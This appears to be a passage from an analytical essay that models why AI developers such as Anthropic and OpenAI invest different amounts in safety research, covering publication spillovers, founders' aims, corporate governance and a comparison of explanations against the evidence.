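If both developers publish everything, the larger one cuts back but still does more research than the smaller one. If only the larger one publishes, the smaller one increases its research, because the free improvements raise its sales and therefore the value of its own research. The ranking changes only when the smaller developer can use more than about 82 percent of what the larger one learns. That threshold is high, since the smaller developer would have to adapt each method to a different model.

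InstructGPT shows that a published method can spread widely, since other developers soon used human feedback to train their own chatbots. OpenAI kept the model and the practical experience of building it. Publishing the method didn't stop OpenAI from leading the chatbot market after it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Companies are more guarded about research that could speed up a rival. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public assessment, but let METR share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic was more open about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. After OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), noting that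 labs rarely share such data.

Both decisions make sense if companies judge publications by how much they help a competitor. A loss curve shows how fast a company is improving but not its methods, which the evidence Anthropic withheld might have revealed. Developers will therefore probably publish the general ideas from safety-relevant research and keep the engineering private. Because competitors can use the published ideas, developers should spend somewhat less on safety, but this is unlikely to change which one spends more.

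Publishing also has benefits that the table leaves out. It can attract researchers, and it gives buyers evidence that a model has improved, which raises the verified share.

### Founders' aims and company governance

Perhaps the people in charge simply care about safety to different degrees. If so, the market may have little to do with the ranking. The linear model can include this with one more term. Let Wᵢ be the value that firm i's leaders place on each unit of safety research, apart from any profit it brings. The firm then chooses

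sᵢ = [4(vᵢ + Lᵢ)·qᵢ / (4 − g²) + Wᵢ] / k

If both developers capture the full value of their improvements, W has to be 2.84 higher at the smaller developer for it to do as much safety research as the larger one. If both capture only a fifth of that value, a difference of 0.57 is enough. If neither developer earns any return from buyers or from avoiding accident costs, the one whose leaders care more does more safety research, however small the difference. Founders' aims therefore matter most for research on rare disasters, because customers pay least for it.

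Anthropic's prospectus describes a voting structure that would give its leaders unusual freedom to act on such aims. Trustees can elect most of the board, and Anthropic plans to give a company owned by its seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Outside investors who wanted to cut safety research could not outvote the founders on those matters.

The same terms don't oblige anyone to spend money on safety. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks its trustees look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. If the founders' priorities changed, the voting rules would protect the new priorities just as well.

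OpenAI also has formal protections. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and a safety committee can in principle stop the company from releasing a model, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Another critical campaign page, *OpenAI Report Card*, objects that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured.

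The history of the 20 percent pledge is better evidence about a budget than a change of wording, which is weak evidence. OpenAI's nonprofit already controlled the company in 2023, when it made the pledge, and in 2024, when the safety team reportedly still lacked the chips. Formal control by a charity was not enough to get the team the promised chips. Governance can protect leaders who want to fund safety research, but it doesn't seem to make reluctant leaders fund it.

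Anthropic's 6 percent fits this explanation fairly well, because the product market gives a company little reason to do research that only improves safety. Other possible reasons include fear of regulation, the cost of accidents and the need to recruit researchers who care about safety. The founders' concern for safety may also win customers' trust, which would give the company a commercial reason to act on it.

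### How each prediction fits the record

The table compares the main explanations with the evidence for Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Explanation | Which company it favours now | How it fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The larger developer invests more | Anthropic, by revenue | Untested, because the spending figures are not comparable |
| The developer selling trust invests more | Anthropic | Untested for the same reason, and there is no proof that customers pay for safety |
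| Hidden safety weakens the incentive | The one with the higher v + L, probably Anthropic | Anthropic funds some research that buyers can hardly judge, so something other than sales must support it |
| The race for the lead decides | Neither clearly | OpenAI reportedly refused its safety team chips in 2023–24, but accepted costly monitoring in 2026 |
| Founders' aims decide | Anthropic | Fits Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's unkept pledge, but neither shows what leaders want |

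Events at OpenAI partly support the race view. The company refused chips to a safety team while preparing new products, as one would expect from a company in a hurry. But it also paused training and added a fifth to its computing costs for monitoring, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done. Constantin reports that Anthropic, which has the more cautious reputation, saw no need to pause at the time. The two companies may have faced different problems, so this doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful.

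Even perfect spending figures for 2026 wouldn't show why one developer invests more in safety than another. Size and trust are both reasons to expect Anthropic to invest more, and so is its history, since its founders left OpenAI and made safety central to their new company.

Adding Google DeepMind would make a lucky match less likely, but the risk would remain high. Suppose five worthless explanations each predicted a ranking at random. With two companies, the chance that at least one would be right is 97 percent. With three companies there are six possible orders, and the chance is still 60 percent. An explanation that fits three companies may therefore fit by luck, especially if someone thought of it after seeing the figures.

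Changes over time would be more informative, because Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue only in 2026. If size determines which developer invests more, the lead in safety-relevant research should also have passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, probably with a delay. If trust or the founders' aims determine it, Anthropic may have led even when its revenue was smaller.

Regular disclosures would make such a test possible. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for audited reports on how companies use their computing, as do Dean and Larsen. To test the duopoly model, the reports would need a separate category for research that improves both safety and capability. They would also need to cover several years, because changes that affect a whole company, such as new leadership, new laws or a chip shortage, can coincide with a change in revenue.
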